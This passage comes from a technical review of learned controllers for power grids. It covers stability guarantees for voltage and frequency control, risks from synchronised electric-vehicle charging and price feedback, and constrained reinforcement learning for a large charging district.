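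$$V(v(t+1)) - V(v(t)) = -2\,u^\top v + u^\top X u.$$

The first term is the benefit of each controller pushing its own voltage back towards normal. The second is the harm from overshooting, which grows with the square of the correction. If the slopes satisfy the condition everywhere, the benefit exceeds the harm for deviations of any size, even when the inverters hit their limit on the change per step. In the linear model, such controllers therefore return the voltages to normal from any starting point, which is a stronger result than the theorem's guarantee.

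Frequency control is harder. After a disturbance, generators speed up or slow down, and inverters can help by changing their active power. For lines without losses, engineers know a formula for a suitable Lyapunov function. For lines with resistance, which includes most real ones, they don't. Cui and Zhang (2021), in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, train a neural network to serve as one:

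1. Sample many combinations of generator angles and frequencies, half of them close to normal operation.
2. Train a network $V$ to have its lowest value at normal operation and to fall over time everywhere else while a conventional controller runs the grid. Samples that break these conditions go back into the next batch.
3. Train the frequency controller, adding a penalty whenever its actions fail to make $V$ fall fast enough.

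The test used a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and ten generators. It began away from normal operation and cut two lines after six seconds. The controller trained with the penalty returned the frequency to normal within two seconds of the cut. A controller trained without the penalty diverged, while a conventional linear controller remained stable.

Based on the training results alone, an engineer would have preferred the unstable controller to the conventional one. Its average cost was about 14 percent lower, compared with 19 percent lower for the version with the penalty. Each training simulation covered only two seconds (100 steps of 20 milliseconds), which may be too short for a slowly growing oscillation to add much to the average cost.

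The learned function is strong evidence of stability but not proof. It met the conditions at 99.9 percent of the sampled states, and the exceptions lay very close to normal operation. States between the samples could also break the conditions. In addition, the conditions were checked with the conventional controller running, and the learned controller that replaces it is only penalized for breaking them.

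*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves stability by simplifying the problem. It uses a linear model of a small grid with diesel generators and wind turbines. An optimiser computes good responses to many disturbances in advance, and a neural network learns to copy them. During training, a solver also looks for a Lyapunov function of the form $x^\top P x$. Replacing each neuron's activation function with upper and lower bounds turns the stability requirement into a matrix inequality that the solver can check exactly.

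Copying a good controller isn't enough to ensure stability. In one study, a linear controller trained to imitate the optimiser without a stability constraint limited the first dip in frequency as intended, but the frequency then began to diverge. With the constraint added, the frequency settled.

In a detailed simulation, a sudden imbalance of 0.75 MW lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the turbines' help and to about 59.5 Hz, the permitted minimum, with the neural network controlling them. In tests on the simpler model, however, the frequency sometimes fell slightly below the limit because the network did not copy the optimiser exactly. The optimiser uses as little control effort as possible, so it lets the frequency fall to the limit and leaves no margin for these errors. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit.

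### What the guarantees assume

Stability also does not ensure that voltages stay within 5 percent while new disturbances keep arriving. Suppose a controller removes 10 percent of the deviation at each step, and each step adds a new disturbance of up to 1 percent. If the disturbances all push the same way, the deviation can grow toward 10 percent even though the loop is stable. A filter that corrects voltage commands deals with the limits more directly.

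The proof for the 33-bus feeder also relies on a linear model that ignores line losses. This seems to be its least worrying assumption. The slopes in the 2025 study of conventional inverters came from a linear model, and they worked in a simulation with the full equations. Raising the slopes by 10 percent made the voltages unstable, which suggests that the linear limit was also fairly accurate, at least for the hour of load tested.

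Delay is more serious. If a controller acts on a measurement that is one step old, the single-bus equation becomes $v(t+1) = v(t) - xk\,v(t-1)$, and the limit on $xk$ falls from 2 to 1. At $xk = 1.5$, a deviation that would halve at every step without the delay grows by about 22 percent per step on average. Delays also matter when devices interact. *Parameter Conditions to Prevent Voltage Oscillations Caused by LTC-Inverter Hunting* (2021) studies inverters that share a network with a tap-changing transformer, where the inverters and the transformer can keep reacting to each other's corrections. In its example, with a 3-second delay in the inverters, the transformer has to wait at least 51 seconds before acting.

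The condition also requires the matrix $X$. Cui and colleagues argue that operators can estimate it from smart-meter data collected over time. But operators rearrange networks for maintenance or to balance load, sometimes every hour according to Yeh and colleagues, after which the estimate may no longer match the network.

Halving the permitted slopes during training is a simple precaution that keeps the loop stable if the real network is up to twice as sensitive as the model. For linear controllers, the same margin covers a one-step delay, but not a one-step delay and doubled sensitivity together. The drawback is a slower response to ordinary voltage deviations.

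#### Controlling a network without knowing its layout

Yeh and colleagues drop the assumption that the operator knows the network. Their controller keeps every network model that fits the voltages and commands so far. At each step it picks one of these models and chooses commands that would also be safe for similar ones. If a voltage still goes outside its limits, the new data rule out a sizeable part of the set, so the controller can make only a finite number of these violations. If no model fits the data, the layout must have changed, and the controller starts again.

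The guarantee is weak in practice. The researchers tested a model-selection method on a network with 55 buses besides the substation, and their upper bound on its number of mistakes exceeds $10^{2400}$. A better method would greatly lower this bound, but it takes too much computation for a network of that size. The guarantee also requires inverters more than twice as powerful as the ones in the tests.

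The measured results are far better than the bound. Over a simulated day of 14,400 six-second steps, with the full power-flow equations and no knowledge of the network's layout, at least one voltage was outside its limits in an average of 16 steps, or about a minute and a half. With the layout known, there were no violations. Oddly, the simpler linear model gave worse results, averaging 662 steps with violations when the layout was unknown and 88 when it was known. The method needs a central computer with measurements from across the network, a requirement the local controllers were designed to avoid.

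#### Adjusting slopes during operation

In *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, Dong and Cui (2026) use local controllers that each have a straight-line response and adjust their own slope. Each controller records its own voltage for a while, multiplies pairs of past deviations, and adds up the products. In the linear model without new disturbances, the sum shows exactly how a change in that controller's slope would affect the voltage cost of the whole network. This works because a change in reactive power at one bus affects the voltage at a second bus exactly as much as the same change at the second bus would affect the voltage at the first.

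Over 30 simulated days on the 33-bus feeder, with the full power-flow equations, voltages were outside the limits for 0.9 minutes a day with the learning controllers, compared with 20.8 minutes with controllers that kept their initial slopes. The learning controllers raised their slopes when load rose in the afternoon, so a higher fixed slope might have achieved part of the improvement.

The controllers can learn without a network model, but the proof that they are stable assumes that every slope they are allowed to use satisfies $K \prec 2X^{-1}$, where the matrix $K$ contains the slopes. Setting that range requires enough knowledge of the network to ensure the condition holds. Within the range, a poorly chosen slope will not make the voltages unstable.

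#### Limits on total reactive power

Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, criticize earlier reinforcement-learning methods with stability guarantees for ignoring the limits on an inverter's total reactive power. The criticism applies to the 33-bus study, which limits only the change at each step. Small inverters can easily reach their total limit.

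Their own controllers learn from an optimiser's solutions, without trial and error. Each one learns a curve that gives a target for reactive power at each voltage, and the inverter moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way to the target at each step. The targets always lie within the inverter's capacity. If the curves never rise with voltage, the network returns to a unique resting point from any start as long as

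$$\epsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{(\lVert X \rVert L + 1)^2}\right\},$$

where $\lVert X \rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$ and $L$ is the steepest slope of any curve. With an eigenvalue of 1 and a slope of 3, the inverter may move at most an eighth of the way per step. Even a steep curve is therefore safe if the inverter follows it slowly enough.

The drawback is that the voltage doesn't settle at its normal value. On a single bus with these numbers, a quarter of the original deviation remains, because the inverter supplies reactive power only while the voltage deviates from normal. The controllers of Cui and colleagues keep correcting until the deviation is gone, if the inverter has enough capacity.

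### Can a learned controller beat a standard one at supporting voltage with cars?

Cars with two-way chargers can support voltage with both active and reactive power. In *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation*, Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2026) trained a SAC controller to do this on a simulated 34-bus feeder with one or five charging hubs. Each hub could supply 500 kW of active and 400 kVAr of reactive power.

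They compared the learned controller with *droop control*, the standard method, in which each hub uses a fixed curve to set its power from its own voltage. The learned controller instead received the voltages of all monitored buses. The table shows for how many hours of the day the feeder's average voltage was more than 5 percent below normal.

| Test | No control | Learned controller | Droop control |
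| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hub, mild overload | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| One hub, mild overload, limited by available cars | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| One hub, heavy overload | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Five hubs, mild overload | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Five hubs, heavy overload | 17 | 15 | 2 |

The learned controller roughly matched droop control under mild overload but did much worse with five hubs under heavy overload. In the heavy-overload case, it raised the average voltage from 0.883 to 0.949 of normal, while droop control raised it to 0.998. Because these figures are averages, the voltage at some buses must have been lower.

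According to the abstract, the learned controller performs within 10 percent of the standard method, droop control, under heavy overload and prioritises keeping cars available and charged. The 10 percent figure is true of the voltages themselves, but the learned controller improved them only 57 percent as much as droop control did. Prioritising the cars doesn't explain this gap, because the reward contains only voltage terms and the five-hub test assumes that the cars always have enough energy.

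Droop control did well because heavy overload calls for a simple response: pushing every hub close to its maximum. The learned controller had more information and had trained on even heavier loads, but it didn't learn to do this. More training or a different reward might fix this.

In the test limited by available cars, neither controller helped much. This result may understate their benefit, because the battery model counts reactive power as energy drawn from the battery. Reactive power actually uses mainly inverter capacity and draws little energy from the battery beyond losses.

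The study's daily simulation uses one-hour steps, so it doesn't test stability on the timescale at which inverters act. Droop control can be unstable too, and Zhu and Liu expect it to become more prone to instability on larger networks, so it needs a slope check as well. That check is easy on a fixed curve, but there is no equally simple check for a SAC network with two layers of 256 neurons.

The case for replacing droop control with a general-purpose learned controller looks weak for ordinary voltage support. Learning has done better where it shapes a local response curve or adjusts its slope within limits that engineers have already proved safe. That kind of learning produced the 18 percent saving on the 33-bus feeder. An operator who doesn't need the saving can use a linear droop curve.

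## Many loads moving together: what unstable charging could do to the grid

A badly tuned voltage controller mostly affects its own feeder, but chargers across a country could affect the entire grid if enough of them changed power at the same moment, because everything connected to it shares one frequency. To prevent this in Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require smart chargers at homes and workplaces to wait a random time before they start charging or change the charging rate.

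The delay can last up to 600 seconds, and the charger picks a new one, to the nearest second, for every change. The charger must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, in case someone raises the maximum remotely. The delay doesn't apply if the driver overrides it, if another device has already applied one, or if the charger is providing the grid with a service that needs an immediate response.

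The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) explains that chargers switching at the same time, for example when power returns after an outage, could destabilize the grid. Parallel Parliament's record of a House of Lords debate, *Tuesday 30th November 2021* (2021), gives a fall in electricity prices as another possible trigger. The regulations exclude public chargers and those of 50 kW or more, so they wouldn't cover a public site like the 20-port one in the first section.

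A million simple timers set to the start of a cheap tariff would synchronise charging without any RL, but learned controllers make synchronisation easier in two ways. Copies of the same network give the same command when they receive the same inputs, and a single network that runs a whole fleet can change every car's charging at once.

### How many chargers it takes

When load suddenly rises, the extra energy first comes from the rotation of the generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When load suddenly drops, the frequency rises. Fast reserves stop the change within seconds, and slower reserves then take over. If the frequency still moves too far, automatic relays disconnect customers or generators.

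European law defines a *reference incident*, the sudden imbalance that fast reserves must at least be able to cover. For continental Europe, it is 3,000 MW in either direction, according to the EU regulation as quoted by Spain's energy regulator, CNMC. About 430,000 home chargers drawing 7 kW each would together draw 3,000 MW.

The 3,000 MW figure is a useful yardstick but not an exact breaking point. For years the continental operators kept reserves equal to the reference incident, which proved to be enough, according to the *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. In December 2025, Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* replaced that approach with a probabilistic calculation. Under the regulation, such a calculation should aim to keep reserves from running short more than once in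 20 years.

Britain has a separate and smaller grid. Its version of the law, *Part IV Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, refers to the largest imbalance that one sudden change could cause, such as the loss of a generator, rather than a fixed number. If that imbalance were 1,800 MW, about 260,000 chargers would match it.

Two-way charging roughly halves these numbers. A car that switches from charging at 7 kW to discharging at 7 kW changes the balance by 14 kW, so about 215,000 such cars could produce a 3,000 MW swing.

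All of these chargers would have to switch within seconds of each other, and the British delay prevents that. If 3,000 MW of charging is spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 5 MW per second, which gives power stations time to adjust. Demand still rises by the full 3,000 MW, so the delay doesn't protect equipment that can't carry the total load.

### An overloaded street

Suppose a transformer rated at 200 kW serves 50 homes, each of which draws 1 kW at night. Thirty cars charging at 7 kW would bring the load to 260 kW, 30 percent above the rating. Many of these sessions wouldn't overlap if drivers charged whenever they got home, but a cheap rate that begins at midnight makes them start together. The random delay spreads the starts over only ten minutes, and charging takes hours, so the transformer carries the full 260 kW by ten past midnight.

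The heat from a transformer's windings grows with the square of the current, so a 30 percent overload produces 69 percent more heat. The oil around the windings takes hours to warm up, so a short overload does little harm, but a long one ages the paper insulation. A common engineering rule is that the aging rate of ordinary insulation doubles with every 6 °C rise at its hottest point. At 18 °C above the rated temperature, it ages eight times as fast, so three hours at that temperature use up a full day of normal life.

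Transformer damage from small, repeated overloads is easy to miss in a trial. A learned controller could overload a transformer slightly every night for a year without causing an outage, and the transformer could then fail a decade early.

A heavier overload blows a fuse, and the street loses power immediately. When the power comes back, the cars that were charging may all restart together, along with every heater and refrigerator that has been off. The load can then be higher than the one that blew the fuse. The random delay gives the other appliances time to settle before all the cars return.

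A power cut on one street hardly affects the wider grid, but the danger grows when the same software makes the same mistake on thousands of streets on the same night. Three recent events show what can happen when a lot of equipment reacts together. RL caused none of them, but the physics would be similar if a learned controller moved as much power.

### Virginia: equipment that disconnects itself

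At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in an area of Virginia with many data centres. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The grid's protection cleared each one correctly, but about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected.

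The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, traces most of the loss to the way data centres' protection systems count voltage disturbances. Typically, after three disturbances within a minute, a data centre switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third and stayed off for hours.

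The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return. The voltage rose to 7 percent above normal because lightly loaded lines lose less voltage, and operators had to disconnect capacitor banks to lower it. Neither change threatened the grid. NERC points out that operators had long planned for the sudden loss of big generators but not for a loss of load on this scale.

About 214,000 chargers at 7 kW would draw the same load. The counting rule is reasonable for one building, since repeated dips can be a sign that the supply is about to fail. It became a problem because many buildings used it and were hit by the same dips. A charging policy copied to 200,000 homes could contain a similar threshold that would be harder to find, because nobody wrote it down and it may apply only to a combination of inputs that never came up in testing.

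A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which operates the grid there, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some load had already returned when the second began. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, considers poor *voltage ride-through* the likely reason for the disconnections, meaning that the equipment didn't stay connected through a brief disturbance.

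PJM was supplying almost 100,000 MW at the time and brought generation and load back into balance within nine minutes. The two waves are more worrying than the total. If several hundred thousand cars stopped charging at once, voltages would rise, and other equipment might disconnect to protect itself. The charging controller's testers would probably have modelled the cars but not how other equipment would react.

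### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, that kind of chain reaction, involving generators instead of data centres, blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW in about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

A 49-member expert panel found no single cause for the blackout of 28 April 2025 (ENTSO-E, 2026). Its final report lists oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in generators' output, and generator disconnections, among other factors. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve cascading generator disconnections together with rising voltage.

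A generator disconnects to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. If it was absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, its loss makes the voltage rise further, and the next generator reaches its limit. Losing so much generation also leaves the grid short of power, which lowers the frequency.

The blackout shows why 3,000 MW is a poor measure of voltage risk. The reference incident concerns the balance of power across the continent, while voltage depends on where a change happens and how much control is left nearby. In a region where voltages are already high and few power stations are regulating them, a charging fleet might do serious damage by dropping much less than 3,000 MW. It is hard to say how much less, because so many things went wrong together in Spain that we can't cleanly estimate the effect of any one alone.

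### Controllers that react to a price they change

A charging fleet could also create the disturbance itself and then keep reacting to it. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses what happens when consumers pay the wholesale price as it changes. Consumers don't submit bids, so the operator has to set each price without knowing how they will respond, and their response affects the next price.

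They found that the outcome depends on the ratio of consumers' price sensitivity to producers' price sensitivity. Prices can become more volatile as this ratio rises, and the system may become unstable once it exceeds one.

A simplified version of the loop works like the single-bus voltage controller in the previous section. Suppose generators supply 200 MW more for every €1 rise in the price per MWh, so each extra 1,000 MW of demand raises the next price by €5. If a fleet cuts its charging by 150 MW for every €1 rise, the ratio of its response to the generators' is 0.75. If it cuts by 250 MW, the ratio is 1.25. The table shows deviations from normal, starting with a price €4 above it.

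| Interval | Price, ratio 0.75 | Demand, ratio 0.75 | Price, ratio 1.25 | Demand, ratio 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +€4.00 | −600 MW | +€4.00 | −1,000 MW |
| 2 | −€3.00 | +450 MW | −€5.00 | +1,250 MW |
| 3 | +€2.25 | −338 MW | +€6.25 | −1,563 MW |
| 4 | −€1.69 | +253 MW | −€7.81 | +1,953 MW |

With the stronger response, demand rises by about 3,500 MW between the third and fourth intervals, more than the European reference incident. The swings stop growing once every car is either charging at full power or off, but they continue. They could also interfere with the grid's slower reserves, some of which take up to 15 minutes to activate. If the fleet reversed every 15 minutes, these reserves might take effect just as demand reversed, making the next imbalance worse.

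A small change can be enough to make a stable market unstable. In a simulation from *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (2016), the market was stable when a parameter for how steeply generation costs rise was 1.92, and unstable when it was 2.04. A market could therefore work well for years as flexible demand grows, then become unstable after a fairly small further increase.

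The same analysis found that a market can become stable again if consumption also depends on past consumption. In the example above, suppose the fleet's new deviation is 80 percent of its response to the new price plus 20 percent of its previous deviation. Each deviation is then −0.8 times the last, instead of −1.25 times, so the swings shrink, but the fleet gives up some cheap energy.

#### Why training may not reveal the problem

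Researchers usually train charging controllers on recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the controller does. This is accurate enough for one car park. But if an operator installs the same controller in 400,000 homes, their combined purchases move the price, creating a feedback loop that the simulator didn't include.

A controller that is better at its task may also be more dangerous in this respect. The hospital controller in the first section cut the electricity bill by almost two thirds by moving charging to cheap hours. An operator would want that from one site, but across a whole fleet it means a very strong response to price and a high ratio.

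However, many customers with variable tariffs get their prices a day ahead. Their suppliers can predict that cars will charge in the cheapest hours and buy the energy in advance. The cars still start together, but generators' schedules already include the demand and the grid operator knows when it will come. Fleets could also bid how much they would buy at each price, so that the market price accounts for their response. The model of Roozbehani and colleagues fits best where fleets react to prices close to real time and nobody knows how they will react. It also leaves out line and generator limits, so its threshold of one is better read as a warning than as a design value for a real market.

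#### Whether a random delay would help

The British delay spreads each change over ten minutes, but its effect on price swings depends on how the market measures demand. Suppose the price changes every 15 minutes. If the next price depends on demand at the end of the interval, all the chargers have switched by then, and the swings still start to grow at a ratio of one.

If the price depends on average demand over the interval, the delay helps, because only two thirds of each change affects the average for the current interval and the last third affects the next one. In the simple model above, this raises the limit on the ratio from 1 to 3. With half-hour prices, the delay covers a smaller part of the interval, and the limit rises only to 1.5.

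### When one company controls the chargers

The delay protects least against a fleet under central control. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposed replacing the 2021 regulations with rules for several kinds of smart appliance, with the changes to the delay expected to take effect in late 2026. The proposal uses the term *herding* for many devices responding to the same signal. It would drop the delay whenever a device is following instructions from a *load controller*, a company that manages many devices remotely. It would also let users override the delay only for a single charging session, because some companies had read the old text as allowing them to switch it off permanently.

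That exception is reasonable because a company that sells fast support to the grid can't deliver it if every charger waits up to ten minutes. But the exception removes the random delay in the case where one faulty learned controller could switch the most chargers at once.

The UK government would let load controllers adjust the delay across their devices, under licence conditions that require them to protect grid stability. In August 2026 it confirmed that it plans to require the licence from March 2028, subject to Parliament's approval. It also intends to exempt companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit and don't provide services to network operators or wholesale traders. Depending on the final wording, this might exempt controllers that only shift demand to times when prices are low, even though they are the most likely to cause price swings.

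BEAMA, the manufacturers' trade association, argues that the delay should operate only where there is a real risk of herding. But a charger can't tell from its own measurements whether thousands of others are about to switch too. A random delay works without that information, which is a good argument for leaving it on by default.

The proposal also covers outages. When power returns, a remotely controlled charger should cancel its old schedule, stagger any load it resumes and wait for new instructions. The government planned to introduce this as voluntary guidance and make it a legal requirement from 2029.

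### RAND's simulation of operators with wider choices

Power stations and companies that buy electricity for groups of customers may also use AI. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens as more of them adopt it.

They adapted an existing game with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much to consume on behalf of their customers. Each player receives its own benefit or pays its own cost, minus a large penalty for any gap between total supply and demand. At every step, the simulation cuts some players off from communications and picks one player at random to make a new choice, provided it isn't cut off. The player chooses action $a$ with probability

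$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is its payoff and a higher $T$ makes the best action more likely. With $T = 2$ and two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, the player picks the worse one about 12 percent of the time.

The "AI-enabled" players could choose any action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, which ranged from one to twelve AI-enabled players of each kind. They measured performance by the total welfare of all players, which was near zero at its best.

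With one AI-enabled player of each kind, welfare rose slowly and steadily. With three, it rose faster and stayed high. With six or more, it rose faster still, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much worse state. In the original game, welfare in this state was about −4.5 million, and runs that reached it never recovered.

This is because a player with a wide range of options occasionally chooses a very bad one, such as a huge jump in output. The next player may be unable to compensate or may make its own mistake. Players limited to small changes make small mistakes that others can easily correct.

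Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI could harm the grid in this way if its possible actions are unconstrained, a significant share of operators use it, and it has some chance of making inefficient decisions. They also tested AI that acted more often, lost communications less often, or chose the best action more reliably, and none of these changes caused a similar collapse.

The result depends less on AI than the paper's framing suggests. In the original game, every player could already choose from the full range, and runs collapsed there too. Tapia and colleagues mainly added a cautious human player who takes small steps. Their simulation is therefore better evidence for limiting step size than for limiting AI. Also, nothing in the simulation learns from experience the way an RL controller does.

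Limiting the steps has a drawback too. When the AI-enabled players were also limited to small changes, runs settled at a welfare of about −970,000, which is far better than −4.5 million but much worse than the roughly −15,000 reached in runs with few AI-enabled players.

For a charging fleet, the equivalent would be a cap on how many megawatts the operator may add or drop per minute. Unlike a random delay in each charger, the cap would also bind a central controller, though it would need an exception for emergency grid support. The RAND study isn't enough to determine where to set the cap, because Tapia and colleagues tested one algorithm, only partly reproduced the original game's results, and didn't model overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also expect that algorithms based on stochastic gradients, which include most deep RL methods, may perform better.

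## A 600-port charging district: learning with priced constraints

A cap on how fast a fleet changes its load would help the wider grid, but it wouldn't stop the fleet from overloading a local transformer. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested a learned controller on a simulated Dutch district with 600 charging ports and 122 substations. The 20-port site in the first section was their other test site.

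At both sites, the controller must follow the purchased profile without overloading any transformer or sending cars away undercharged, and it doesn't know departure times or battery levels. About 1,000 cars charge in the district each day, and the substations' limits range from 95 to 760 kW.

The controller, TC-CPL (Transformer-Constrained Charging Policy Learning), uses SAC with one network shared by all ports. It starts as a copy of an existing rule, and training automatically adjusts the penalties for overload and undercharging.

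### One network for every port

The same small network processes each port's data. For each transformer, a second network combines the average output for its ports with the share of ports in use and the transformer's limit and headroom. A third network handles site-wide data such as the purchased power level. The actor uses all three outputs to set each port's command. It has 117,634 parameters whether the site has 20 ports or 600.

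The ports all choose at the same moment, but unlike independent copies of a network, each takes into account the headroom and a summary of the other cars behind the same transformer. In shorter training runs on the 20-port site, removing the transformer data cut mean satisfaction (the average share of its expected charge that a car has when it leaves) from 97.0 to 83.4 percent.

The actor doesn't choose the charging command from scratch. It adjusts the command $a^0$ that Round-Robin would have sent:

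$$a = \mathrm{clip}(a^0 + \rho\,\delta,\ 0,\ 1),$$

where $\delta$ is the actor's output, between −1 and 1, and $\rho$ is the largest adjustment it may make. With $\rho = 1$, it can reach any command. The researchers also fill the replay buffer with 100,000 steps of Round-Robin before learning starts. In the shorter runs, these stored steps raised satisfaction from 95.8 to 97.0 percent when the actor was adjusting Round-Robin's commands. But satisfaction was higher still, at 98.2 percent, when the actor chose its commands directly, and removing both measures also raised it.

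### A price that follows the violations

During training, the learner's reward is its tracking score minus the overload and the shortfall in satisfaction, each weighted by its own Lagrange multiplier. The replay buffer stores the tracking score, overload and shortfall separately, and the algorithm applies the current multipliers each time it draws a stored step. Changing a multiplier therefore also changes what the learner learns from old experience.

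After each batch of training days, the algorithm measures the violation $v$, here the mean overload in kWh per day, and updates the price $\lambda$:

$$I_n = I_{n-1} + K_i v_n, \qquad \lambda_n = K_p v_n + I_n.$$

The *integral* $I$ accumulates past violations, and the *proportional* term $K_p v_n$ responds to the latest one. The study uses $K_p = 5$ and $K_i = 2$, starts the overload price at 10 and keeps it between zero and a cap of 500. If three successive batches have overloads of 4, 1 and 0 kWh a day, the prices are as follows:

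| Batch | Overload (kWh/day) | Integral | Proportional term | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The satisfaction price starts at 5 and follows the same rule. When satisfaction is above the target, the violation is negative, so this price can fall again.

Training uses stricter targets than the final test. It starts counting overload at 5 percent below each transformer's limit and requires mean satisfaction of 98 percent instead of 95. These margins leave some room for the trained network's errors.

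### Why a price can oscillate

The traditional update has no proportional term, so the price is the accumulated violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this is integral control, which is prone to oscillation. The price rises while any violation remains, even a shrinking one, so it is highest just as the violation ends, when the learner no longer needs such a strong penalty. The learner becomes too cautious, and the price then falls for so long that violations return.

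A simplified example shows the effect of the proportional term. Suppose a site is allowed to overload its transformer by 5 kWh a day and currently overloads it by 9 kWh, so the violation is 4 kWh. At a price of 20, the policy doesn't change. Each update lowers the daily overload by 0.1 kWh for every unit the price is above 20, and raises it by 0.1 kWh for every unit the price is below 20. The integral starts at 10.

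| Update | Violation, integral only | Price, integral only | Violation, both terms | Price, both terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 18 | 4.0 | 38 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 38 | 0.0 | 24 |
| 8 | −4.0 | 22 | −0.4 | 19 |
| 11 | −2.2 | 2 | 0.0 | 20 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 19 | 0.0 | 20 |

With the integral term alone, the violation returns to 4 after 14 updates, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Using both terms shrinks the swings by about 29 percent per update.

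Stooke and colleagues derive the same effect for a general learner. If $x$ is the list of policy weights and $g(x)$ the violation, the integral rule makes the weights move according to

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g(x) = 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the speed at which the price adapts and $A$ depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $A$ as the friction. A proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes the friction to $A + \beta\nabla g\nabla g^\top$. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it never reduces the friction.

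They tested this with PPO on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the integral term alone, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. Making the price adapt faster removed the oscillations, but the price then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high. A third term, which raises the price when costs are climbing, also prevented overshoot.

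Others have had less success with these extra terms. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a controller that uses them and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the terms often fail to beat the traditional update in practice.

The charging study doesn't provide much evidence for the proportional term either. Its overload target is zero and overload can't be negative, so the integral never falls and the overload price can't go through the cycle in the example. When the researchers removed the proportional term in shorter runs, overload didn't clearly change and satisfaction rose slightly. When they allowed 0.5 kWh of overload a day, the price did cycle down to zero, even with the proportional term.

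### Results on the district

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues trained each learner five times and tested all the controllers on the same 100 days. "Fixed prices" is TC-CPL with hand-chosen prices of 100 for overload and 50 for satisfaction. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) handles constraints differently. The last row is the best schedule an optimiser could find knowing the whole day in advance.

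| Controller | District: overload (kWh/day) | District: tracking error (kWh/day) | District: satisfaction | 20 ports: overload (kWh/day) | 20 ports: tracking error (kWh/day) | 20 ports: satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate charging | 3.98 | 5,727 | 0.997 | 5.23 | 143 | 0.998 |
| Round-Robin | 3.59 | 3,411 | 0.959 | 1.86 | 100 | 0.974 |
| DDPG, tracking reward only | 1.33 | 7,756 | 0.823 | 5.58 | 130 | 0.995 |
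| PPO, tracking reward only | 0.98 | 7,502 | 0.845 | 0.31 | 151 | 0.873 |
| CPO | 0.0041 | 12,036 | 0.686 | 0 | 211 | 0.691 |
| TC-CPL, fixed prices | 0.0019 | 2,526 | 0.988 | 0.0004 | 124 | 0.975 |
| TC-CPL, self-tuning | 0.0017 | 2,494 | 0.989 | 0.0014 | 122 | 0.985 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 1,562 | 0.994 | 0 | 94 | 0.994 |

In the district, self-tuning TC-CPL did better than Round-Robin on every measure. It lowered overload from 3.59 to 0.0017 kWh a day. It reduced tracking error by 27 percent, about half of the possible improvement, and delivered 16 percent more energy. Mean satisfaction rose from 0.959 to 0.989, and the share of cars leaving with less than 95 percent of their expected charge fell from 24 to 6 percent.

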